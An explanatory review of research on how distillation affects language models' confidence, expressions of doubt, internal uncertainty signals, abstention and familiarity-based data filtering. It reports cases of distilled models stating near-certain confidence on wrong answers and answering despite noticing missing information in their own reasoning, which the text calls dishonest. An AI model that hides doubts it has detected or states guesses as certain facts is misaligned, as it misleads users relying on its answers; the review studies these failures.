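If the teacher always sees a correct solution to the question above, its target is 1.0, while the student's success rate is 0.4. The proof is short because the proposition nearly restates the assumption that the context helps. The proposition compares the target with the student's success rate at a fixed moment, but that rate rises as the student learns from the teacher. It therefore implies that the overconfidence gap is positive, but not that it grows.

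In principle, a teacher with the solution could make the student more honest. It scores the confidence line after the student has written its answer, so it could favour a low number whenever that answer is wrong. Averaged over many attempts, this would teach the student its true success rate. Zhang and colleagues expect the teacher to favour numbers near 1.0 instead. The teacher may partly be copying that number from its prompt. In the teacher prompt they print for one of their two training methods, the demonstration ends with a stated confidence of 1.0.

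### More confidence, smaller gaps

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, two small open models, on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tasks that require choosing the right software tool and inputs. In the method called SDFT, the teacher sees a reference demonstration. In SDPO, it sees a successful attempt that the student made during training. The table gives mean stated confidence and the overconfidence gap in percentage points:

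| Model and task | Confidence, before | SDFT | SDPO | Gap, before | SDFT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 0.897 | 0.972 | 0.935 | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.949 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 0.911 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

Confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as the diagnosis predicts. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight, although the paper's text describes it as expanding. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's confidence rose by 7.5 points under SDFT, while its accuracy rose by 18 points, from 31.0% to 49.1%. Under SDPO, its accuracy reached 80.6%. Expected calibration error and Brier score also improved in every comparison.

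The models had little room to become more confident. Qwen3-8B's confidence on the tool tasks was already 97.1% before any distillation, so it could rise by at most 2.9 points. Most of the overconfidence in these results existed before distillation.

A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning also weakens the case against the privileged teacher. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO, a common method that rewards correct answers and uses no teacher. The GRPO models had higher expected calibration error than the SDPO models in three of the four settings. Training for accuracy alone can leave a model about as badly calibrated as training with a teacher that has seen the answer.

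Under SDFT, though, Qwen3-8B's confidence on the tool tasks became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had strictly higher confidence 39.6% of the time before training and 8.5% afterwards, because the trained model gave almost every answer a confidence close to 1. When asked to retrieve the Bible verse Proverbs 18:24, for example, the model chose the right tool but added settings the user hadn't asked for, which counted as an error, and stated a confidence of 1.00. But SDFT improved the same measure for Qwen3-8B on science and for Olmo on the tool tasks, and SDPO improved it in all four settings.

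The best support for the diagnosis comes from tests on a different task from the one used in training. After SDFT on the tool tasks, Olmo's confidence on chemistry questions rose from 0.831 to 0.903 while its accuracy slipped from 33.8% to 32.9%, so the gap between them widened from 49.3 to 57.4 points. In the other three tests, the gap widened by less than a point, which is too little to count as evidence. The tool-use accuracies are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests a test set of only 68 questions.

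After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry and then on the tool tasks, it scored 64.7% on the tool tasks, the same as before any training. But its confidence had risen from 0.971 to 0.999, and was never higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. The researchers also tested a remedy that replaces the number in the confidence line with the student's own measured success rate.

### From extra context to a larger teacher

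The teacher in these experiments has the same parameters as the student, or a running average of them, so it doesn't store more facts. All of its advantage comes from the prompt. Most distillation uses a separate, larger teacher whose advantage is stored in its parameters, so the results may not apply to those cases.

Much of the mathematics still applies if $Z$ stands for what the teacher knows and the student doesn't. The student can't tell from the question whether its teacher would be right, and the teacher is right more often than the student on average. The same thing happened with answers in the birthplace example, where a student without the facts copied an average of its teacher's responses.

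But a larger teacher is also uncertain about some answers, and copying its hedges helps the student on questions that are hard for both models. A teacher that always has the solution in its prompt provides much less of this benefit.

Teachers also differ in how confident they sound. Zhang and colleagues asked the chemistry questions of twelve large models from early 2026 or before. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 83.8% correctly and stated a mean confidence of 83.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 71.9% correctly but stated 99.7%, while GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident, with 63.3% accuracy and 60.8% confidence. A student that kept Qwen3-8B's original accuracy of 31% but copied its teacher's average confidence would be overconfident by about 53 points with Claude as the teacher and 69 with Gemini. A well-calibrated teacher would therefore reduce the student's overconfidence but not remove it.

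### Evidence from separate teachers

Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, measured confidence using a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about 80 times the size of its student. The student, DeBERTa-v3-base, is a classifier with 86 million parameters that picks an option and writes no text. Confidence here means the probability a model gives its top choice, averaged over the test questions, which were five-option algebra word problems from the AQuA-RAT dataset.

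| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
| Student of the teacher's output probabilities | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Probe on the teacher's internal states | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

The ordinary logit-distilled student was overconfident, but less so than its teacher. It also learned little, given that guessing would score 20%. The teacher's confidence was already unjustified here, so the student copied its miscalibration. In the experiments with privileged context, the teacher's confidence was justified, but the student copied it without the context that supported it.

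To fix this, Brown and Russell used the correct answers to train a probe that predicts the right option from the teacher's internal states. The probe was more accurate and much better calibrated than the teacher's own output. A student trained on the probe's predictions had a gap of 6 points instead of 21.

This comparison is good evidence that confidence passes through the training signal. The two students had the same architecture and trained on the same questions, and the only difference in their training was the source of their target probabilities. Their confidence differed by 12.5 points and their accuracy by only 2.8. The size of the effect may not hold elsewhere, because the training softened the target probabilities and gave the correct labels 30% of the weight in the loss. The remedy also requires access to the teacher's internal states, which a closed model's interface doesn't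 provide. A classifier's probability on a multiple-choice problem is also quite different from a chatbot's claim to be sure.

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) suggest that a teacher's unjustified confidence might come from reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, which encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues had argued. *Distillation Traps and Guards* proposes that distillation then passes this habit to the student, and that this may explain why some students wrote fluent but false answers to factual questions.

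Those students were unusual because the researchers, to study how distillation fails, had trained the teachers to diverge from small models while keeping their own scores high. Qwen3-1.7B answered 74.4% of the questions on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, correctly before distillation from such a teacher and 26.3% afterwards. The teacher scored 83.9%. Accuracy fell so far that it is hard to say what part inherited overconfidence played.

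Zhan and colleagues see a sign of overconfident guessing in questions where at least one of 16 attempts is right but the most common answer is wrong. This pattern was already common before distillation. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the original Qwen student's most common answer was right on 27% of questions, and at least one attempt was right on 68%. After the harmful distillation, these figures fell to 8% and 38%. The researchers didn't measure stated confidence or compare teachers with and without reward training, so their proposed cause remains a hypothesis.

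The same paper has firmer evidence about ordinary teachers. The researchers checked whether a teacher's token probabilities favoured the correct or incorrect responses that a student had written to the same question. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, on difficult graduate-level questions, the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter teachers favoured the incorrect responses for 59.7%, 61.5% and 65.6% of prompts, respectively. On mathematics, all three did so for 35–39% of prompts. These teachers would therefore often have reinforced the student's confident mistakes on hard factual questions, even though a teacher better informed than its student could in principle mark such mistakes down.

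### What happens when training removes doubt

A model can also express uncertainty in its reasoning, with phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?". Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, tested what happens when training removes such phrases. They told each model to solve problems without expressing doubt, kept 800 of its solutions that reached the correct answer, and fine-tuned it on them. The table gives the number of problems, out of 30, that each model solved in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition:

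| Model | Before | After training without doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 15 | 9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 24 | 13 |

The largest model's score fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. Every solution in its training data was correct and in its own words, so neither errors nor unfamiliar wording explains the drop. However, problems that a model can solve without reconsidering are probably easier than average, which could also explain it, and the experiment has no comparison group trained on the model's normal solutions.

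*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, adds that comparison and links the loss of doubt to privileged context. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model 100 problems that it usually got wrong. Working alone, it used words of doubt such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" an average of 182.5 times per response. With the full solution in its prompt, it had little reason to question the steps, and the average fell to 8.8. The responses also became much shorter, but the rate of such words still fell from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

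They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Its own unaided solutions | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Solutions written with the answer in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Training on its unaided solutions changed little, so the harm came from the content of the other set. Those solutions expressed less doubt, but they were also shorter, at about 2,000 tokens each compared with 12,000. The student may have lost the habit of working at length as well as the habit of questioning itself, and this experiment can't separate the two.

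The first paper's results suggest that expressing doubt has some effect of its own. Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions partway through, inserted a short expression of doubt, and let the model continue. About 15% of the failures then ended in a correct answer. The phrases helped more than restarting from the same point, even though they didn't indicate where the mistake was.

These expressions of doubt are still a poor guide to whether a model is right. In four reasoning models, about three quarters of the corrections that began with unprompted doubt were to reasoning that was already correct. The doubt helps because it triggers a check, which does little harm when nothing is wrong. Neither paper measured whether removing doubt made the models' confidence in their final answers less accurate, so the papers show only that it made the models less competent.

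The harm also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues note that the SDPO method shortens responses and raises scores quickly in chemistry, but lowers scores in mathematics. They attribute the difference to the range of problems. A direct style works well if training covers a narrow set of question types and the test repeats them. On unfamiliar problems, though, the model needs to detect when an approach is failing. This may be why SDPO did so well on the chemistry questions in *The Illusion of Certainty*.

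Students can learn to express doubt as well as to drop it. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on 800 solutions from reasoning models, in which "Wait" appeared an average of 77 times. Three base models improved, one of them to 2.6 times its earlier AIME score, but other models trained on the same data got worse. Before training, the models that improved already assigned a reasonable probability to words like "Wait", while the others assigned them a very low probability.

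### Distillation during pretraining

All the experiments above distil a teacher into a student that has already been through pretraining. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, used distillation during pretraining itself, with more encouraging results. They trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 10 to 300 billion tokens of text. Each then helped to pretrain a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. At every position the student learned both from the real next token and from the teacher's full set of probabilities:

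$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{logit}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on the teacher. With the best value of $\alpha$, 21 of the 24 teachers improved the student's average accuracy over 15 benchmarks, compared with ordinary pretraining. The largest improvement was 4.3% in relative terms, or less than 2 percentage points. Lu and Liu chose the best of six values of $\alpha$ separately for each type of evaluation, which may flatter the smallest gains.

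Also, 21 of the teachers improved the student's perplexity on kinds of text outside its training data, by up to 8.9%. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it gets much worse when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. A student that had become much more overconfident without learning anything would have done worse on it. But perplexity also improves when a model has learned more. Lu and Liu's main results cover perplexity and accuracy, not confidence, so they don't establish that the students became less confident.

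Distillation may do less harm in this setting. The student trains on real text alongside the teacher's probabilities throughout, so the text can correct the teacher's mistakes. The full probabilities also include information about the teacher's uncertainty. A teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same amount of text, still raised benchmark accuracy by 1.5%, so part of the benefit does not depend on a gap in knowledge between them.

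More capable teachers did not always produce larger gains. With 8-billion-parameter teachers, the student's gain in benchmark accuracy peaked at 4.3% when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, and fell to 2.8% at 300 billion. Lu and Liu conclude that how well a teacher suits its student matters more than its strength. This result is consistent with students gaining less as the gap between their knowledge and the teacher's grows, but Lu and Liu didn't test that explanation.

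### Agents that take many steps

Most of these confidence measurements concern a single answer. An agent that plans, calls tools and acts on the results makes many linked decisions, and it can be calibrated on each one without being calibrated about the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, states 90% confidence at each, and gets 90% of steps right. It completes all ten correctly about 35% of the time if its errors are independent ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), but 90% of the time if each run is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

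Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show more formally that calibration on individual steps doesn't guarantee calibration on whole runs. They also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all runs could also hide overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

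A distilled agent could inherit its teacher's confidence at each step but make more mistakes than the teacher, and those mistakes would affect every later decision. The tool tasks in *The Illusion of Certainty* don't test this, because the model states only one confidence level per response. Zhang and colleagues leave confidence at each step of a long task to future work. As of early December 2026, researchers have done little to test whether calibration passes from teacher to student over a long run of actions.

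## Does a distilled model still register what it does not know?

A distilled model that states guesses as facts may have lost the internal signal that separates questions it can answer from those it can't, or it may still have that signal but its answers no longer reflect it. Users can't tell these faults apart, but developers would need to repair them differently. A small adjustment might be enough to bring a surviving signal back into the answers, but if the signal is gone, developers have to find out what the model knows and retrain it to recognise its limits. There is fairly good evidence that a signal survives for questions that are themselves faulty, such as problems with missing information, but much less evidence about whether one survives for facts that a particular model lacks.

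### What a linear probe measures

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers to predict a property of the prompt or of the model's answer. Researchers record the activations $x$ at one layer for some labelled examples, then fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

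The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so $p$ serves as the probability that the property is present. The language model itself doesn't change.

A common measure of a probe is its AUROC, or AUC. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example with the property than to a randomly chosen example without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on how many examples of each kind the test contains.

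A probe's label matters as much as its score. A probe can be trained to predict either whether a question has an answer at all or whether a particular model will answer it correctly. Only the second label corresponds to the model's knowledge boundary, because whether a question has an answer doesn't depend on the model.

### Honesty after ordinary fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that a model still registers what it does not know after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, made it much less honest on FalseQA. FalseQA mixes ordinary questions with ones that rest on a false premise, such as whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds.

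Probes trained on the fine-tuned model to tell the two kinds of question apart had high AUROC at every layer. Probes trained on the original model did too when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning had apparently left the signal readable in much the same form.

Before training the probes, Shi and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned model on examples that included "I don't know" answers. Its honesty recovered substantially after only 60 training steps, which they take as a sign that the underlying ability was intact.

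The fast recovery is weaker evidence than the probes, because a model can quickly learn to refuse more often whether or not a question is answerable. The study reports an F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question gets an F1 of 66.7. The study also reports a refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. A full run of the same retraining raised F1 on FalseQA from 56.5 to 68.6, but the refusal gap fell from 23.3 to 20.9 points.

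This is also limited as evidence about distillation because the training answers did not come from a teacher model, and a false premise is not the same as a fact the model lacks.

### Restoring the original neurons

Shi and colleagues also designed a repair that needs no further training, called Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration. It first estimates how much each neuron matters for honesty and for the new task, using 128 examples of each. The estimate, $s$, is the average squared gradient of the loss, which is large when small changes to a neuron's weights would affect the loss strongly. Each neuron then gets a priority:

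$$r = s_{\text{hon}} \log \frac{s_{\text{hon}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

The method selects the highest-priority half of the neurons in each layer, then resets them to their original values in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed them most. This resets about 20% of the parameters. Because the rest of the network has also changed, the method then adds a correction that brings the output of these layers on the honesty examples closer to the original.

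The table gives results after fine-tuning on HotpotQA. F1 and the refusal gap are averages over five tests of unanswerable questions:

| | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy | Extra examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7% | – | – |
| Retrained on "I don't know" data | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1% | 5,000 | 8.8 min |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 70.3 | 39.9 | 29.6% | 9,000 | 31.0 min |
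| Neurons restored | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3% | 256 | 3.9 min |

Shi and colleagues report that the repair recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty. It takes little compute and barely reduces accuracy on the task, but it requires the original model's weights.

The averages obscure a poor result on FalseQA, where the probes had worked so well. F1 rose to 68.3, but the refusal gap shrank from 23.3 to 17.6 points, so the repaired model was more cautious but worse at telling false-premise questions from ordinary ones. Assuming equal numbers of each, these figures imply that it refused about 89% of the false-premise questions and 71% of the ordinary ones, up from 50% and 26% before the repair. On questions about non-existent concepts, however, the gap grew from 13.8 to 35.8 points.

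The choice of neurons also mattered less than the method's name suggests. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen neurons, with the correction, gave an average refusal gap of 36.3 points, nearly half of the full improvement. Part of the benefit may therefore come simply from moving the model back toward its original state.

That would limit its use for most of DeepSeek's small R1 students. These started from models without ordinary assistant training, so they may never have had a habit of expressing doubt to restore.

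### Is there a conflict with the reasoning-model results?

Yao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that distillation partly erases the uncertainty signal, but their table of probe results appears to contain question-answering scores instead. Even with the right figures, the two studies would not be measuring the same thing:

| | Shi and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model after training | Llama 8B assistant, fine-tuned on HotpotQA | R1-distilled Llama 8B |
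| What the probe predicts | Whether the question has a false premise | Whether this model will answer correctly |
| Test questions | FalseQA | TriviaQA |
| Probe | Trained on one model and also transferred to the other | Trained on each model |
| Measure | AUROC | Accuracy |

The two studies' conclusions could both be true, because a student could still represent that winged leopards are odd but no longer represent which jazz musicians it has facts about. Yao and colleagues' labels also change after distillation, because the student answers different questions correctly, and probe accuracy depends on how many it answers correctly. Neither study establishes what happens to a distilled student's knowledge boundary.

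### Probes on distilled models

Probes suggest that models distilled from R1 retain some signal of what they do not know. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models mathematics problems from an existing dataset, SUM, whose creators had made them unanswerable, for example by deleting key information. The prompt told the models to answer "I don't know" to these problems. The R1-distilled Llama 8B did so for only 16.9% of them, and the distilled Qwen 7B and 14B models for 21.1% and 37.0%. Yet linear probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with increasing accuracy as the reasoning went on, in most cases reaching over 80% by the end.

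The probe may be detecting what the model has already written rather than uncertainty it has not expressed, because by the end of its reasoning a model has often stated that something is missing.

The signal was still good enough to help the model abstain. Liu and colleagues used a probe to monitor the model's reasoning and steered the model towards abstaining when the probe detected an unanswerable problem. The distilled Llama's abstention rate rose to 60.9%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only slightly, from 62.0% to 60.9%.

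*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests more directly whether distillation disturbs internal representations. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to the R1-distilled versions. AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. A probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, so much of a rotation can leave the score unaffected. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for assistant training, with probes from base models still able to read information that the trained versions refused to give.

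Harmfulness is a different property from missing knowledge, though, and Tsatsos also found that his probes partly relied on wording. On a second set of prompts, the Llama probe's AUC was only 0.03 higher than a text-only classifier's. Probes for false premises need the same comparison, because a question about winged leopards contains an unusual combination of words.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how distillation changes a student model's internal signals of which factual questions it can answer. Such a study would train probes on the student before and after distillation to predict which questions each version answers correctly, and compare the probes with a text-only classifier.

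### AbstentionBench

The effects of distillation are clearer in behaviour. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Each question has no known answer, rests on a false premise, depends on opinion, may have an outdated answer, lacks necessary details or is unclear about what the user wants. The datasets also include answerable questions, to catch models that abstain too often. A small Llama model judged whether each response abstained, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

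Two of the 20 models had learned to reason from a stronger model's text:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Both students became more accurate, but their abstention rates fell by an average of 24 points. Each student started from the assistant listed above it, so these results, unlike Kini and colleagues', compare the same model before and after training. They show that the training reduced caution in these two models.

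It is less clear that the teacher's knowledge was responsible. Llama 3.1 scored 0.66 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 with 405 billion, so abstention on this benchmark depends little on a model's knowledge. The test procedure may also have encouraged the reasoning models to commit to an answer, because Kirichenko and colleagues added the words "Final Answer" to the models' text after at most 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

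One of their examples is a question about how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, with the rest of the problem left out. In its reasoning, s1.1 writes several times that the ladder's length is missing. It then tries 5 metres, 6 metres and other lengths, and works backwards from the answer options. Its final answer is option B, 6√2 metres per second, and does not mention the missing length.

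To see how common this was, the researchers let the judge read the reasoning too. The judge then found more expressions of uncertainty on unanswerable questions, but also on answerable ones. This was especially true of s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. A caveat in the reasoning is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the model has detected a problem.

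### Dishonest or mistaken?

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the R1-distilled Qwen 14B on questions with missing information. The model's reasoning recognised the gap in 45.3% of the questions, but the model abstained on only 18.6%. Out of 100 such questions, it would abstain on about 19, recognise the problem but answer anyway on about 27, and never mention the problem on about 55.

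The 27 answers are dishonest because the model's own reasoning contains the grounds for doubt. Judging by the written reasoning, the 55 are better described as mistakes. Neither group amounts to lying, because nothing here shows an intention to deceive. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer.

Prompting the model to check for missing information before answering raised abstention to 52.7% and reduced correct answers on complete questions only from 91.8% to 89.1%. Much of the failure was therefore easy to reverse without changing the model. The prompt also raised the share of gaps the model recognised to 56.5%, so some of the improvement came from finding more gaps, not just from reporting them more often.

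Probes can't settle how dishonest a model is, because researchers may be able to read a signal that the model doesn't use. A probe's weights come from the researchers' labels, and activations contain a great deal of information about a prompt. A probe could probably detect whether a question begins with "How", even if that had no effect on whether the model answers. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) gives an example closer to self-knowledge, in which probes could read from reasoning models' activations whether an answer was correct, yet the models kept rechecking answers that were already right.

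Liu and colleagues' monitor doesn't close this gap either, because an outside program read the signal and intervened. Training a student on its probe's scores could create a link between the signal and the answer, but wouldn't show that one existed before. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) outlines a better test, which changes only the uncertainty signal and measures whether the model acts differently. If strengthening the signal made a distilled student abstain on questions it would otherwise get wrong, but not on those it would get right, that would be good evidence that the student could use the signal.

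## Can choosing data by what the student knows prevent the problem?

Another remedy, student-relative filtering, changes the training data before training starts. Developers find out what the student can already recall, then remove or alter the teacher's answers that go beyond it. In experiments so far, this reduces false claims, sometimes by a lot, but it can make answers much shorter. A student trained without refusals may also still answer every question. Adding "I don't know" labels teaches the student to refuse, though it may also refuse questions it could have answered.

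### The procedure

1. Before training, have the student answer each prompt several times. Changing the worked examples in the prompt between attempts and sampling with some randomness gives a fairer picture than a single answer.
2. Compare the student's answers with the teacher's. For short answers, it is enough to match a name or a number. For long ones, a language model splits the teacher's answer into separate claims, and each claim gets its own check.
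3. Compute familiarity, the share of the student's $K$ answers $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_K$ that agree with the teacher's answer $y^*$:

$$f = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_k \text{ agrees with } y^*\right]$$

4. Keep the example if familiarity is high. If it is low, drop the example or relabel it as "I don't know". Rewrite a long answer so that it contains only the familiar claims.

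Whether a fact counts as Unknown depends on how many answers the student gives. If the student has probability $p$ of producing a fact on each attempt, it will miss that fact in all $K$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^K$. With ten attempts and a 10% chance each time, about 35% of such facts would count as Unknown. *REIN* (2026), a method for training models to abstain, notes that its own estimate of the knowledge boundary also depends on the number of samples, as well as on the current model and the sampling settings.

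### A thousand teacher answers

Suppose a teacher has written 600 short answers that state one fact each and 400 long answers that make ten claims each. The developer wants to train two students, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, and samples ten answers per prompt from each. For each student, the developer keeps a short teacher answer if at least three of the student's ten answers agree with it. If one or two agree, the developer drops it, because the student is usually wrong but has some knowledge of the fact. If none agree, the developer replaces it with "I don't know".

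One of the longer answers might include this sentence: "Harriet Backer was a Norwegian painter, born in Holmestrand in 1845, who studied in Munich and Paris and painted interiors." If the 1B student can recall only her nationality, profession and subject, its version becomes "Harriet Backer was a Norwegian painter of interiors." If the town is the only detail the 30B student can't recall, its version omits just that. If a student can recall none of an answer's claims, a refusal replaces the whole answer.

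The totals might look like this:

| | 1B student | 30B student |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers kept | 150 | 390 |
| Short answers dropped | 90 | 60 |
| Short answers relabelled "I don't know" | 360 | 150 |
| Long answers kept whole | 20 | 140 |
| Long answers rewritten | 260 (4 claims left on average) | 240 (7 claims left on average) |
| Long answers replaced by a refusal | 120 | 20 |
| Examples to train on | 910 | 940 |
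| Share of these that are refusals | 53% | 18% |
| Claims left in long answers, out of 4,000 | 1,240 | 3,080 |

Neither student can safely use the other's file. The 30B student's file contains 390 short answers stated as fact, at least 240 of which the 1B student can't reliably produce. More than half of the 1B student's own file is refusals, so that student may learn to refuse too often. The developer could drop some of the unfamiliar examples instead of relabelling them.

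This procedure would still be needed if the teacher's answers were checked for truth. Suppose a fact-checker finds that 30 of the 600 short answers are false. Removing them helps both students, but at least 330 of the remaining 570 are still facts that the 1B student never produced, and training on those would teach it to guess just as false answers would. A truth check is still useful, because the familiarity test will keep any misconception that teacher and student share. Where the teacher is wrong and the student is right, the test will also relabel something the student knows as "I don't know".

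### Verified documents against the model's own text

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested truth and familiarity separately. The researchers fine-tuned three assistants, each with about 7 billion parameters, to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself, which wrote ten answers to each prompt. They split the text into claims and filtered it in one of two ways. The external filter kept claims that the reference document supported. The internal filter used a linear probe on the model to predict whether each claim was true.

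The table gives the percentage of claims in new plot summaries that the reference documents supported:

| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 13.6 | 28.7 | 47.4 |
| Wikipedia | 34.4 | 21.4 | 25.8 |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 64.8 | 36.9 | 37.3 |
| Own text, claims kept at random | 52.1 | 34.5 | 50.5 |
| Own text, external filter | 67.5 | 50.9 | 59.1 |
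| Own text, internal filter | 70.9 | 52.3 | 59.2 |

Training on verified text made Gemma and Llama less accurate than no training at all, with the worst results on plots, although it improved all three models on biographies. In all nine combinations of model and subject, accuracy was highest after training on the model's own text, selected with the internal filter, even though the claims in that text were true less often than those that passed the external filter.

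The source of the text mattered more than the choice of filter. Switching from Wikipedia to the model's own externally filtered text added between 4 and 33 points, while replacing the external filter with the internal one added at most 8. The first comparison may exaggerate the effect of the source, because the researchers trained on the Wikipedia text for ten times as many steps to make up for having one document per subject instead of ten. Gekhman and colleagues had found that unfamiliar facts do the most harm after many passes.

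The row for Wikipedia with the internal filter is the most relevant to distillation, because it shows what happens when a developer filters text from a better-informed source by what the student appears to believe. Accuracy rose by 6 to 30 points compared with unfiltered Wikipedia text. For Llama's biographies, however, the probe rejected every claim in the Wikipedia text and left nothing to train on. The probe also doesn't measure belief alone, since it learned from labels that a fact-checking model had assigned to other subjects.

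The gains came with a large loss of detail. The share of supported claims in Mistral's biographies rose from 29.6% to 76.6%, but the average number of claims per biography fell from 63 to about 10, and the model refused 29% of requests, up from 1%. Multiplying the two averages suggests that a typical biography went from about 19 supported claims to 8. Part of this loss came from the experiment's design, because the researchers cut all the training answers to the same short length to make the comparison fair. Keeping the same number of claims, but choosing them at random instead of by familiarity, raised the supported share to 53.4%, about half of the full improvement.

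### Filtering ordinary distillation data

The plot summaries and biographies had a reference document for every answer, but most distillation data has none and mixes factual questions with advice, rewriting and other tasks. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025), Si, Zhao and colleagues built NOVA, a filter for such data. They tested it directly on text written by teacher models, using Alpaca's 52,002 answers and a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4.

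NOVA combines two estimates of familiarity. The first concerns the prompt. The student answers it several times, and NOVA measures how widely the answers' internal representations spread out. If the student has stored the relevant facts, its answers should be similar. The second concerns the teacher's answer. A separate model groups the student's answers by meaning and finds the group to which the teacher's answer belongs. The share of the student's answers in that group is $F_{\text{res}}$. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the answers' representations and $c$ for a constant, the score is

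$$F_{\text{familiarity}} = \frac{F_{\text{res}}}{F_{\text{ins}}}, \qquad F_{\text{ins}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + c$$

NOVA also scores each example for quality, using a model trained on expert preferences. It then averages the two rankings and keeps only the top examples. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B trained on the GPT-4 answers. MT-Bench tests how well a model follows instructions in conversation.

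| Training data | Biography claims supported | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by NOVA's quality score alone | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Top 5% by Nuggets, another quality filter | 47.2% | 66.2 |
| Top 5% by NOVA | 50.5% | 64.6 |
| Top 5% by familiarity alone | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| All examples, then preference training (SELF-EVAL) | 47.2% | 53.1 |

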